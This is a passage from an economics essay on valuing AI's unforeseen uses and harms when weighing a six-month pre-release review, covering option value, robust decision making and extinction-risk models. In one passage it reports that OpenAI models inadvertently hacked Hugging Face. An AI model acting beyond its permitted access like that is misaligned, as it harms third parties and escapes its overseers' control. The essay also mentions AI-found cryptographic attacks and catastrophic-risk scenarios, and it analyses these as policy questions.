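Averaging the value of past unforeseen uses is not a reliable way to estimate the value of future ones, because a few may account for most of the value. Suppose there are 1,000 unforeseen uses, of which 999 are worth $1 million a year each and one is worth $5 billion a year. The true average is about $6 million. An analyst who studies 100 of them at random has a 90 percent chance of missing the $5 billion use and estimating an average of $1 million. If the sample includes it, the estimate is $51 million.

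The same problem can arise without a one-off exceptional case. Suppose one use in 100 is worth more than ten times the minimum, one in 10,000 is worth more than 100 times the minimum, and so on. The average use is then worth twice the minimum. If each tenfold increase in value makes uses only about 13 times as rare, the average is 11 times the minimum. If it makes them 10 times as rare, the average is infinite. A few dozen past cases would not be enough to tell whether uses become 13 times as rare or 10 times as rare.

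### Adding "none of the above"

Economists have studied how a sensible person could make choices while knowing that their list of possible outcomes is incomplete. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, an early version of their theory, Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed that a discovery should not change the relative odds of the outcomes the person already knew about. If success was five times as likely as failure before a new side effect came to light, it is still five times as likely afterwards.

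People in that version always believe that their current list is complete, even after events have repeatedly proved them wrong. To fix this, Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, added an outcome that means "none of the above". Their example is a choice between two medicines for the same condition. One has been in use for years, while the other is newer and did better in tests but might have long-term effects that nobody has imagined. The person choosing needs two extra numbers, the probability of "none of the above" and a value for it, called the utility of the unknown. This value is high for someone excited by the unknown and low for someone frightened by it.

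Suppose a success is worth 100 points and a failure is worth 0. The old medicine works 70 percent of the time, so it is worth 70. The new one works 75 percent of the time, fails 15 percent of the time and does something else 10 percent of the time, so it is worth 75 plus a tenth of the value the patient gives to "something else". A patient who values that unknown outcome at 0 will choose the new medicine. One who values it at −100 will choose the old one, because the new one is then worth only 65. The two medicines are worth the same to a patient who values the unknown outcome at −50.

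Suppose researchers then find that the new medicine can cause muscle pain, with a probability of 4 percent. The patient might take that 4 percent out of the 10 percent for unknown effects, leaving 6. Or the patient might take the discovery as a sign of more surprises to come, and put the chances at 70 percent for success, 14 percent for failure, 4 percent for muscle pain and 12 percent for effects still unknown. Success is five times as likely as failure in both cases. Karni and Vierø observe that exploring the Earth left fewer places to discover, while discovering the structure of DNA made scientists realise how much more they had to learn.

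An agency can use the theory to include unknown outcomes in its estimate, but the theory does not supply their values. The utility of the unknown comes from a person's choices, and there is no obvious reason why an official's excitement or fear should set the value of a rule. Using a single number for all unknown outcomes would also give a cure and a new weapon the same value, so an agency would need at least two numbers, one for good surprises and one for bad.

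Analysts can sometimes estimate the probability of a new use. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies the same theory to someone who samples objects and sometimes meets a kind never seen before. In 1953, I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate the chance of meeting a new kind, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. For example, an analyst could sort 10,000 chatbot conversations by use. If 300 of the uses appeared only once, the chance that the next conversation would show a new use would be about 300 in 10,000, or 3 percent. This method doesn't estimate what a new use is worth, or what a more capable model would make possible.

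### Borrowing from earlier technologies

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a group of past cases similar to the new one. Medicine provides some of the better counts of uses discovered later. Doctors first used beta-blockers for two heart conditions, and by the 1990s for more than 20 conditions, including high blood pressure and alcoholism. But ten times as many uses does not mean ten times the value, because some of those conditions are much more common or more serious than others.

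Histories of technology also cover successes more than failures. Rosenberg acknowledges that he chose some of the most important innovations of the century and that most attempts at innovation fail. Suppose 20 technologies each had known uses worth $1 billion a year at launch. One later had unforeseen uses worth $50 billion a year, four had unforeseen uses worth $1 billion a year each, and the other 15 had none. On average, the unforeseen uses were worth 2.7 times the known ones, but an estimate based only on the most successful technology would be 50 times.

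An advocate of faster release could reply that AI has already succeeded, so it should be compared with technologies that people had already adopted widely, which would make the bias towards winners smaller. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025. But the comparison should be with later generations of successful technologies, because the review rule delays the next version of something people already use, not AI as a whole. An analyst would have to count, for example, how many new uses came from the tenth generation of computer chips that the ninth could not have supported, and Rosenberg's stories do not provide that count.

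New uses of an invention often depend on other developments. Lasers were of little use to telephone companies without optical fibre, and more than 25 years passed between the first lasers and the first transatlantic optical-fibre cable in 1988. If a regulator had delayed the laser by six months, telephone users would have lost nothing unless the laser was the last thing needed. In the same way, an unforeseen use of an AI model may depend on new equipment, changes in the law or a generation of workers who have grown up with the technology. The review rule delays only the uses for which the model is the last thing needed.

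People can also find new uses for models that are already on sale. The rule does not delay those discoveries, and some users may explore an older model more thoroughly while they wait for the new one.

### Cryptography and mathematics in 2026

ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. An analyst at the time would probably have listed drafting text, answering questions and writing code first among its uses, and cheating and fraud first among its dangers. Few would have included breaking candidate encryption standards or proving new theorems, both of which AI had helped to do by the end of 2026.

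Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affects any system in use. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard until its designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

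Whether this was a benefit or a harm depends on who finds such weaknesses first. Governments will not adopt a weak scheme, which is a clear gain, but an attacker could use the same skill against a scheme already in use. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, includes the discovery because people could exploit it. An analyst might count the HAWK result as a lost benefit if a rule delayed it, or as a prevented harm if a rule restricted it, but should not count it at full value as both.

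Anthropic's researchers found the attacks in the HAWK case while the company was holding the model back. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, calls the model "(still) unreleased". This suggests that a period before release can reveal abilities that nobody had listed, which supports the review rule if reviewers use the six months to explore as well as to run a fixed set of tests. However, a few dozen reviewers will try far fewer things than millions of users, and Marconi's experience suggests that inventors are not always the best judges of what their inventions are for.

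An unexpected danger also appeared that month when, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The newspaper reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. In an open letter in August, a group of technology companies predicted that AI would carry out more cyberattacks, and more complicated ones, in the coming months. The companies added that the same advances are giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

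The mathematical results raise a different problem. Developers had been testing models on competition mathematics for years, so by 2026 "AI proves theorems" was a familiar use, but nobody could predict which theorems AI would prove or what they would lead to. A proof has no customers or price, and its practical value may come decades later from a use nobody has yet described. If economists valued new theorems with the surveys and sales figures they use for chatbots, they would put most of them at close to zero.

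### Harms nobody has described

Analysts who cannot list a model's future uses cannot list its future harms either. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm they will cause to others. It criticises the EU's AI Act for defining systemic risk as "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, which leaves out those nobody can foresee.

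Writers on each side tend to consider only unknown harms or only unknown benefits. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution because AI might do near-existential harm, although they also want governments to stay flexible. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, warn that overly strong rules reduce experimentation and worsen an existing shortage of investment in innovation. Both can be right, so it is a mistake to use one of these arguments to justify a large allowance for unknown harms or benefits while counting the other as zero.

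It is unclear whether people tend to underestimate unknown harms or unknown benefits. Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, cite research suggesting that people often underestimate rare disasters, which would lead agencies to allow too little for unknown harms. But Rosenberg notes that the side effects of medicines get far more public attention than their unexpected benefits, even though such benefits are common. This imbalance would lead agencies to allow too little for unknown uses.

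### Multiples of known value

The simplest way to include unknown uses in an estimate is to assume they are worth some multiple of the known ones. Under the review rule, being six months behind costs users $4 billion a year in known uses. With a multiple of 1, each year's new models would also add $8 billion to annual value through unknown uses, so being six months behind would cost users another $4 billion a year.

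| Unknown uses, as a multiple of known ones | Added loss per year | Total loss from delay per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $4 billion |
| 1 | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| 5 | $20 billion | $24 billion |

Compliance adds $0.2 billion in every row, so the estimate depends far more on the multiple than on anything an agency could learn about firms' paperwork. The analyst has almost no evidence for choosing that multiple. The same multiple can also reflect very different beliefs. A 10 percent chance each year of a new use worth $80 billion gives a multiple of 1, and so does a 1 percent chance of one worth $800 billion.

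The table also assumes that the review delays every unknown use. If three-quarters of them would arrive no sooner without the review, perhaps because they depend on some other invention, the added loss in the bottom row falls from $20 billion to $5 billion. The table also leaves out unknown harms, which a delay would postpone too. If unknown uses are worth five times as much as the known ones, and unknown harms do damage equal to three times the value of the known uses, postponing both costs a net $20 billion − $12 billion, or $8 billion a year.

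Multiples are still useful for finding conclusions that do not depend on them. Cutting the review from six months to three months halves the loss from delay whether the multiple is 0 or 5. Each month cut from the review is worth $0.67 billion a year with a multiple of 0, $1.33 billion with 1 and $4 billion with 5. If extra reviewers costing $60 million a year can shorten the review by a month without missing more flaws, hiring them is a good idea at all three multiples. Multiples can also show whether unknown uses could change the decision. If a rule is clearly worth having with a multiple of 5, or clearly not worth having with a multiple of 0, there is no need to argue further about unknown uses. A break-even test finds the multiple at which the answer changes.

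Applying a multiple of 5 cannot show that the loss is $20 billion, because the 5 is not based on anything about AI. Anyone could apply it to a rule on medicines, aircraft or fertiliser with as much justification. Rosenberg similarly wrote, in an essay published by BBVA OpenMind, that knowing scientific research is likely to bring unexpected benefits is hardly a guide to how much a government should spend on it.

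Using a multiple also assumes that unknown benefits are proportional to known ones, which is not always true. Michael Faraday's 1831 discovery of how to generate electricity with magnets had no practical uses at the time, so any multiple of its known value would have been zero. According to a story that Rosenberg repeats, when a member of Parliament asked what it was good for, Faraday replied that he did not know, but that one day the government would tax it. At the other extreme, an AI model that is slightly better at transcribing meetings could have a large known value and no unexpected uses.

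### Asking experts

Structured expert judgement is a more careful way to choose the numbers. The analyst asks each expert separately for a range instead of a single figure, tests the experts on questions whose answers the analyst already knows, and gives more weight to those who did well. This can work for a question such as how many firms will adopt a new model within a year. It is much harder for uses that no one has described, because the analyst does not know what to ask. Experts can also misjudge future uses, as Marconi, IBM's president and the Academy's committee did.

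Experts can forecast how much of a model's use will be unexpected without predicting the specific uses. An analyst could ask them what share of a new model's use, a year after release, will fall into categories that the developer did not list at launch. The experts can practise on earlier models, and the analyst can score their answers. However, these forecasts do not estimate the value of the unexpected uses.

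The British government has used experts for a different purpose, to help develop AI scenarios. For its first set, the Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts in 2023. Officials picked five major uncertainties, including how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it, and chose two extreme outcomes for each. They removed the combinations that made no sense, which cut the number from 32 to 13, and the experts voted for the five that were most diverse and informative. The new set, from June 2026, has six uncertainties. Its scenarios range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks.

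The British government's scenarios come without probabilities, so an agency cannot use them to calculate an expected value. They assume that the government does nothing, which makes them a good starting point for several baselines. They would be a poor source for a multiple, because they describe broad conditions, such as how many jobs AI displaces, and an analyst would still have to invent the value of unknown uses in each one. They also go out of date quickly. The government replaced the first set, published in April 2025, after 14 months. In the two years to February 2026, the length of the software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time grew from around 4 minutes to 12 hours.

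### Rules that do tolerably in every scenario

Without believable probabilities, an agency can look for a rule that does reasonably well whatever happens. Analysts at RAND developed a method for this called robust decision making. They start with a proposed policy instead of a forecast and calculate how it would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for what the bad results have in common, change the policy to deal with it, and run the calculations again. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that methods of this kind suit situations in which experts and decision-makers "are sure to be surprised".

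One common test is minimax regret. Regret is the difference between how a policy turns out and how the best available policy would have turned out in the same future. The analyst picks the policy whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the test to climate policy and explains it with the question "what happens if we are wrong?"

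The table below compares no review, a one-month review and the six-month review in four hypothetical futures. Unknown uses are worth either nothing or five times as much as the known ones, and without a review new models would do either $1 billion or $30 billion of harm a year. The one-month review prevents half of the harm and the six-month review prevents 80 percent. Complying with either review costs $0.2 billion a year. Each figure is the yearly loss from delay, compliance and remaining harm, in billions of dollars.

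| | No review | One month | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few surprises (multiple 0, harm $1 billion) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Useful surprises (multiple 5, harm $1 billion) | 1.0 | 4.7 | 24.4 |
| Dangerous surprises (multiple 0, harm $30 billion) | 30.0 | 15.9 | 10.2 |
| Both (multiple 5, harm $30 billion) | 30.0 | 19.2 | 30.2 |
| **Largest regret** | **19.8** | **5.7** | **23.4** |

The one-month review is the best policy in only one of the four futures, but it is close to the best in the other three. Each of the other two policies does badly in at least one future. An agency could therefore reasonably choose the one-month review without deciding how likely each future is.

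The answer depends on which futures the table includes, though. If the harm in the two dangerous futures were $100 billion instead of $30 billion, the largest regret would be $26.7 billion for the one-month review and $23.4 billion for the six-month review. The six-month review becomes the better choice by this measure when the harm exceeds about $90 billion. The agency has avoided stating the probability of a disaster, but it still has to decide how bad a disaster to include, and someone who wants a particular answer can get it by adding an extreme future. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which reviews these methods in climate economics, finds that none of them gives policymakers a unique solution and that choosing the policy with the best worst case is often too conservative.

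The exercise helps people see what they disagree about. With these figures, someone who prefers a six-month review to a one-month one must believe that new models could do about $90 billion of harm a year, that a one-month review would miss nearly everything, or that unknown uses are worth much less than five times the known ones. Each of these claims is easier to debate than whether innovation matters more than safety.

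Even a large set of futures leaves out those that nobody thought of. All 500 of RAND's futures for self-driving cars favoured early release in the long run. That result looks very robust, but none of the futures included the public backlash that the researchers feared, and running 5,000 would not have helped if they left it out too. Nidhi Kalra, one of the two researchers, thought the right answer was probably somewhere between releasing cars that are just better than average and waiting for nearly perfect ones.

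US guidance has given agencies little help with this. Winter and colleagues complained in 2023 that the draft of the new Circular A-4 covered model uncertainty mainly in a footnote. They asked for more examples, especially for catastrophic risks.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments could wait until they know more about how people use AI, but by then the technology may be harder to change. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that too little is known about a technology's harms in its early stages to justify controlling it, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology's effects become visible only as companies turn it into products,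 sell them widely and build them into the way people live and work.

Collingridge was writing about harms, but his dilemma applies equally to forgone benefits. When a government first considers a rule like the six-month review, nobody knows which uses it will delay, and few people will object to losing something they have never had. The benefits lost to an early rule therefore tend to look smaller than they are. Once hospitals and banks depend on a new use, everyone can see its value, and opposition from those who rely on it would make it difficult for the government to take away. Rules also become hard to remove. After a few years, the six-month review would have a staff and a budget, along with private reviewers who earn their living from it.

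The review rule fits the dilemma better than a one-time decision to allow or ban AI, because it applies to each new model. A developer can withhold or change a model before release with little disruption to customers, since none of them has built anything on it. After release, that may be impossible. Winter and colleagues point out that publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, may be irreversible. But reviewers see the model before release, when people know least about what it will do in ordinary use.

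Eguiluz and colleagues stress that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable, although many writers cite it as if it were a reason to give up. He suggested ways of making mistakes easier to correct, such as keeping several technologies available and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. For AI, that could mean keeping older models in service and ensuring that no hospital or bank depends on a single developer. Genus and Stirling add that avoiding big mistakes may require only knowledge of similar past decisions, which a government can have before it knows much about the new technology.

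An agency would also need to estimate how much it would learn in six months. If reviewers can find most dangers by testing a model, the review lets them do so while the model is still easy to change. But dangers and uses may mostly come to light once people start using the model, as Joshua Gans (2024) assumes in one version of his analysis in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In that case, faster adoption is generally better and the review mainly delays learning.

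## Deciding whether to wait for more information

Reviewers may learn something during a delay that changes the decision to release, so an analyst has to value that information as well as the harm prevented. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. An OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for it: the outcome is uncertain, some effects are irreversible, and people can learn more before they commit. If any of these is missing, waiting for information is worth nothing.

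Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied the idea to wild land that a government could either develop or preserve. A government that preserves the land can still build on it later, but one that builds cannot restore the wilderness if people come to value it highly. An analyst who ignores this difference undervalues preservation, even for a government that doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry reached the same conclusion that year. In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argued similarly that a company deciding whether to build a factory should require more than a positive expected profit, because building now gives up the chance to see how the market develops first.

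American agencies can use this reasoning under the name "real options". The 2003 Circular A-4 allows an agency to count the loss of flexibility as a cost of acting at once if waiting will reduce uncertainty and some costs are irreversible. The agency must also analyse the burdens of delay, including harm to health and safety. The passage is about postponing a rule, so it supports waiting to regulate when firms would have to spend money on compliance that they couldn't recover. The same logic supports postponing a product that might do irreversible harm. An analysis of the review rule should consider both kinds of delay, since the government could postpone the rule and the rule itself postpones the release of models.

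The losses from the review rule are partly reversible. Repealing it would end the yearly loss from delay, but a small developer that closed because of the rule might never reopen. Gibson and Tang treat AI regulation as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon. These options have value only if the government is willing to use them.

### Release now or test first

Suppose a developer has built a model with a new capability that, if safe, is worth $10 billion a year to users for two years. There is a 10 percent chance that it is harmful. In that case it brings no benefit and does $100 billion of damage that nobody can undo. Without discounting, releasing it now is worth:

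0.9 × $20 billion − 0.1 × $100 billion = $8 billion

The developer could instead spend a year on a test that reveals the truth, and release the capability for its remaining year only if it is safe:

0.9 × $10 billion = $9 billion

Waiting is better than releasing now by $1 billion, because it gives up a year of benefits worth $9 billion on average but avoids an average loss of $10 billion. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would still approve the release, because releasing now is worth $8 billion, which is more than zero. The $1 billion difference doesn't depend on how long the capability stays useful. If it lasted ten years, releasing now would be worth $80 billion and waiting $81 billion.

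The two choices are equally good when the probability of harm is about 9.1 percent. A shorter test makes waiting worthwhile at lower probabilities, above 4.8 percent for a six-month test and above 0.8 percent for a one-month test.

The answer can change if the harm is reversible or if testing teaches nothing:

| | Release now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test reveals the truth and the harm is irreversible | $8 billion | $9 billion | Wait |
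| The test reveals the truth, but the developer could stop the harm at $10 billion | $17 billion | $9 billion | Release |
| Only release reveals the truth | $8 billion | $0 | Release |

In the last row, a year of waiting leaves everyone as uncertain as before. Releasing the capability for the one remaining year would then be worth −$1 billion ($9 billion − $10 billion), so the developer would never release it.

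The first row also assumes a perfect test. If the test catches only 80 percent of harmful capabilities, waiting is worth $7 billion, which is less than releasing now. The test has to catch more than 90 percent to justify the wait. Even if it catches all of them but wrongly fails one safe capability in nine, waiting is no better than releasing now.

"Option value" can refer to two different figures here, which Traeger (2014) distinguishes in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. The version from environmental economics measures what learning is worth to someone who has chosen to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's version measures the net gain from waiting. In this example the first is $9 billion, because waiting is worth $9 billion with the test and nothing without it. The second is $1 billion, the difference between the values of waiting and releasing now. Adding either to the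 $9 billion value of waiting would count the test twice.

A developer may also be able to release the capability to a few people first. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses firms deciding whether to adopt AI. A firm that runs a pilot pays a limited cost to learn how the technology works in its own business, and can still decide against adopting it. Suppose a year-long pilot with 5 percent of users brings 5 percent of the benefits, risks 5 percent of the damage, and reveals whether the capability is harmful. The pilot is worth 0.9 × $10.5 billion − 0.1 × $5 billion, or $8.95 billion. That is nearly as much as a perfect laboratory test is worth, and a pilot can reveal harm that appears only in use. But it may miss dangers that appear only when millions of people have the capability.

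### Learning from time or from use

Economists have built formal models of how quickly a society should adopt AI. They disagree most sharply about whether people learn of harms by waiting or by using the technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society can learn about a new technology's risk through the passage of time alone. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might prove disastrous, and some sectors that had adopted it would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming. The best policy is therefore to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

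The numerical example starts with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is on its way, arriving after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back to the old one, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

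In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, but only when the damage it could do exceeds the gain from it. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement increases the possible damage. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger share of the total benefit, so a few years' delay at the start matters less. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the gain, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

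The 40 and 60 years also depend on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Early adopters would then take a risk for no benefit, so under the paper's formula no sector adopts for roughly the first 18 years in the slower-growth case, or 9 years in the faster one. If the new technology started more than 25 percent better, the safest sectors would adopt it immediately. People already use AI for many tasks because it is better than what they had before, so these delays are a poor guide to known uses.

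Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but setting it would require detailed knowledge of possible harms. A simpler policy would let low-risk sectors adopt freely and make the others wait until the technology looked safe. A firm could then use a new model to transcribe meetings on release day, while power stations would have to wait. The review rule delays both uses, so more benefits are lost.

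Gans built his model partly as a reply to Acemoglu and Lensman. He calls their assumption "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of potential users who have adopted the technology. The planner in his model chooses how widely to adopt AI in a first period, then chooses again in a second after seeing whether any harm has emerged.

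Suppose full adoption is worth 1 in each period, a harmful technology also does damage of 5, and the planner gives the second period 95 percent of the weight of the first. His model then gives these rates of adoption in the first period:

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Full | Full | 72% |
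| 22% | None | Full | 44% |
| 30% | None | Full | None |
| 40% | None | None | None |

If society can abandon the technology, the chance to learn justifies adopting it at probabilities of harm up to 33 percent, compared with 20 percent if there is nothing to learn. (A January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign where the algebra gives a plus. With the minus sign, the limit would be 48 percent.) If adoption is irreversible, learning makes an optimist more cautious and can persuade a mild pessimist to try the technology on a limited scale.

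Under Gans's assumption about detection, the 5 percent pilot would have only a 5 percent chance of exposing a harmful capability, so a clean result would barely change anyone's mind. The pilot's value would be slightly negative. An agency therefore needs to know whether a particular harm shows up in small groups before it can value a small release.

Neither assumption fits every harm. Laboratory work can reveal what a model can do, as the HAWK attack showed, but Gans doubts that it can reveal how people will respond. For example, he suggests that AI might discourage students by making assessment harder, but give them better ways to learn in the long run. A six-month review could test whether a model writes essays, but it could not show what happens to a school system after five years. An analyst could estimate what share of the harms on the agency's list reviewers could find before release,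 since only that share contributes to the option value of the review.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. Their regulator doesn't know what a firm has learned, or how much more the firm stands to gain than society does. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee against the worst case. The limit caps how far the firm can scale up a technology in each period, and the regulator changes it as evidence arrives. The cap restrains a firm that wants to go too fast. A firm that stays below it may have private reasons for caution, and society benefits from that caution too.

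The proof doesn't establish how high the cap should be, and it assumes that the regulator can calculate the best path from its own information. Still, a review rule that shortened the wait after clean results and lengthened it after worrying ones would be closer to the policy Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend than the fixed six-month wait is.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) leaves out learning and asks what chance of human extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster growth. In its first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption, so the expected loss from one more year of AI is 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's. The gain is 10 percent, so society should continue. If the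 annual risk is 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent and society should stop at once.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to extra consumption, so at some point they should stop running the AI even at a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If it is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57 percent higher, having accepted a 4 percent chance.

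A second model has a single extinction risk at the moment of adoption. These are the largest risks worth taking:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth adds little, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. But a lower death rate can directly offset a higher risk of extinction, since both affect how many people die. Most of the case for taking a large risk therefore depends on what AI would do for medicine, which GDP forecasts leave out.

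These coefficients matter only for gains that would transform living standards. The review rule's $4 billion a year is tiny compared with the income of a large country, so an analyst can add it up in dollars and ignore the coefficients.

Jones acknowledges that his model omits the possibility of making AI safer, either by spending money or by waiting. Later papers have added both. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 fixed a coding error that had caused the best solution to be missed, and the new results include pauses in some cases where the old ones had none. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, analyzed spending. Standard valuations imply that an American would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per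 person. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

### The cost of delay to people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) measures the harm of waiting to launch advanced AI in lives lost. He considers only people who are already alive, and assumes that AI far more capable than humans could keep their bodies as healthy as a 20-year-old's, raising their remaining life expectancy from about 40 years to about 1,400. If the only choice is between launching such an AI immediately and never launching it, launching gives the longer average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

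If safety research can reduce that risk, waiting may be better. A person with 40 years left has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in each year of waiting. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would no longer reduce the AI risk by enough to make up for those deaths. Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
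|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The percentages are relative, so a 10 percent fall lowers a 50 percent risk to 45 percent. Waiting is usually pointless if progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Under the formula, the risk at launch can still be high. With progress of 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 19 percent.

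Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. Giving less weight to distant years lengthens the wait, and so does assuming that people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. A better quality of life after the launch shortens it. Old and sick people have more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy ones. He expects safety research to be most productive just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. Under many sets of assumptions, he therefore advises developing the technology quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

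That pause resembles the review rule, because reviewers would examine a finished model before release. But the rule applies to every new model, including hundreds that will never come near the capabilities Bostrom has in mind. He warns that pausing too early can discredit later pauses, and that badly designed rules can add paperwork without reducing danger.

Bostrom's figures could greatly increase an estimate of forgone benefits. About 170,000 people die each day, so if AI were going to end nearly all of those deaths, a six-month delay would mean around 31 million more deaths. An analyst who used that number would have to multiply it by the chance that AI will do this at all, and then by the chance that the review is what holds the treatments back, since new medicines also need clinical trials. Bostrom does not expect AI short of this level to cut death rates quickly, partly because of those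 trials.

Critics of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected more to its framing than to its algebra. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper's case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader in an online discussion complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people would still quote it as an argument for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the framework the whole truth, but thinks it could be part of a broader view. In his preface to an online version, he acknowledges that he left out the perspective that gives priority to humanity's survival.

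That omission determines the result, because extinction would also prevent every future life. Anyone who gives those lives much weight will accept only a risk far below 97 percent, and will wait longer. Government guidance does not settle how much weight those lives should get, since agencies discount future benefits but have no agreed way to value people who would never be born.

### Delay has to buy something

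Bostrom's waiting times depend on how quickly research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026; not Joshua Gans) examines what a government can promise without knowing that speed. The model caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and lets development finish at most 12 months late, so that a rival cannot take the lead.

The numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements. At full speed, the most dangerous period of development lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Without new safety work, the risk by the end of that period is 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. If a developer put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months in total. If safety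 research is less than 57 percent as productive as the group's judgements imply, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

One way to keep the benefits is to do the safety research first and then repeat the original development path. Customers lose less from this delay than they appear to, because computing power doubles every six months in the model. A developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers to match the progress that would have taken half of them a year earlier, and can use the rest for safety research or customers. If safety research is barely productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. They lose all of the value from the first two years, so an analysis with a short horizon would make the policy look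 ruinous. If research is as productive as the group believes, another version of the plan reduces the five-year loss to 4.1 percent.

Competition between developers also complicates the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares two developers in a race with a planner acting for both. A catastrophe would hurt both developers, so the planner counts the damage to both and waits for a larger gain before deploying than the racing developers do. This is a reason to expect developers left to themselves to release too early, even if each has estimated the risk correctly.

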